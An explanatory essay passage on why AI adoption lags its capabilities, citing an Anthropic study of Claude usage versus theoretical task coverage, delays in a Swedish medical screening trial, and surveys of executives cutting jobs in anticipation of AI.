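People still use AI for far less than it can do. A study by Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic estimated that language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude's actual use at the time covered only 33% of them. The 33% leaves out other companies' models, so the true gap is smaller. The gap could close quickly if most of it reflects habit and unfamiliarity, but any part that reflects the need to check AI's work will close only as AI becomes more reliable or people decide to check less.

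Medicine has delays that better AI can't easily remove. The final results of the Swedish screening trial came about three years after enrolment ended, partly because the researchers had to follow the women for two years. Testing a much better program would involve the same wait if regulators asked for the same evidence. They could accept weaker evidence, or let hospitals adopt a program while the trial continued, but they would have to decide whether the added risk was acceptable.

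In other businesses, employers can cut jobs before AI is able to do the work. AI as Normal Technology cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large reductions in headcount in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they had put to use. In another survey, 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble, so some of the 21% may have wanted to save money anyway. If the rest were sincere, they cut jobs because they expected AI that doesn't yet exist, and they may have to hire again if it arrives later than they expected.
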